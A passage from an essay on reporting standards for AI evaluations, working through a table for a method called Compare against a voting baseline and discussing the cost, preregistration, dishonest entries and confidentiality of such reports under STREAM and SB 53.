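| Failures | Two crashed calls repeated; no problems dropped |
| Files | Every answer, the scoring program and all tuning scores |

The dates show that the team could not have tuned Compare on the test problems. The exact model version matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name. The team used all 500 problems, so it could not have picked a favourable subset.

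The protocol and fallback let someone else run the same method. Without the fallback, a reader would not know whether the six unreadable replies were counted as wrong, left out of the total or put to a vote. The fixed number of calls and the entry on correct answers together rule out the stopping rule that inflated self-correction results in 2023.

The team tried six times as many variants of Compare as of voting, because Compare has more settings. The extra variants don't inflate Compare's score through luck, since the team chose the best variant of each method on the tuning problems and tested it once on new ones. But the team searched more thoroughly for a good version of Compare. With the tuning scores, readers could judge whether a few more variants might have improved voting.

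This calculation assumes that each question has 200 tokens and each answer 2,000. Compare writes nine answers, or 18,000 tokens. It reads the question nine times and the eight earlier answers once, or 1,800 + 16,000 = 17,800 tokens. If one written token counts as much as five read tokens, the total is equivalent to 18,000 + 17,800/5 = 21,560 written tokens. By the same measure, a vote over nine answers uses 18,360 and a vote over 11 uses 22,440. Matching the number of calls would therefore have given the baseline less compute than Compare.

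Compare appears to add 9.2 points when the only baseline is the accuracy of a single answer, but it leads the vote by 1.4 points, or seven problems. Compare was right and the vote wrong on 31 problems, and the reverse was true on 24, so the standard error of the lead is about 1.5 points. The result is compatible with a modest gain or none. Compare did not achieve the diagnostic score.

The entry on failures shows whether the team reran calls that crashed or calls that gave wrong answers. Readers could check most of the other entries against the released files.

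A developer using a similar table to argue that a model is safe would also need to report whether safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had at each task, and whether its score was still rising at the largest budget. Before the test, the developer should also state what score would change the decision to release.

### Cost, delay, carelessness and secrecy

Filling in the table takes little time if the team has kept records. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Running the baseline is more demanding, since a fair vote uses about as much compute as the method itself. A team without that much compute could test both on a smaller random sample, or claim only that Compare beats a single answer.

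Researchers also worry that fixed plans would slow them down and discourage unexpected discoveries. Vaccaro replies that they can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory and confirm them in a separate test. Plans can also allow for surprises. For example, a team might register that it will switch to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90 per cent. She concedes that a plan may commit researchers to an analysis they later think is poor, but they can change it if they explain why. This burden seems reasonable for a claim that a method works, but it would be too much to impose on every early experiment.

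Careless or dishonest entries are harder to prevent. Thomas and colleagues point out that checklists rely on researchers' own reports and have had limited effect. A team could also register many plans and mention only the one that succeeded, though some registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or eventually making every plan public. McCaslin and colleagues tried to discourage empty answers by asking specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Storing the model's answers is a stronger safeguard because outsiders can recalculate the scores. The number of variants a team tried is still difficult to verify, since the team can leave failed runs out of its logs.

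Some details of safety tests could help an attacker. Under STREAM, developers can withhold these details if they show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement. SB 53 also allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, if the developer describes and justifies them. Most of what readers need, such as the number of questions, runs and tokens, is not hazardous.

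When evidence has to stay secret, the public depends on the outside reviewer's judgement. This is a particular problem for safeguards because, as GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes, there is no agreed way to judge whether they are effective. Two competent reviewers could therefore read the same confidential file and reach different conclusions.
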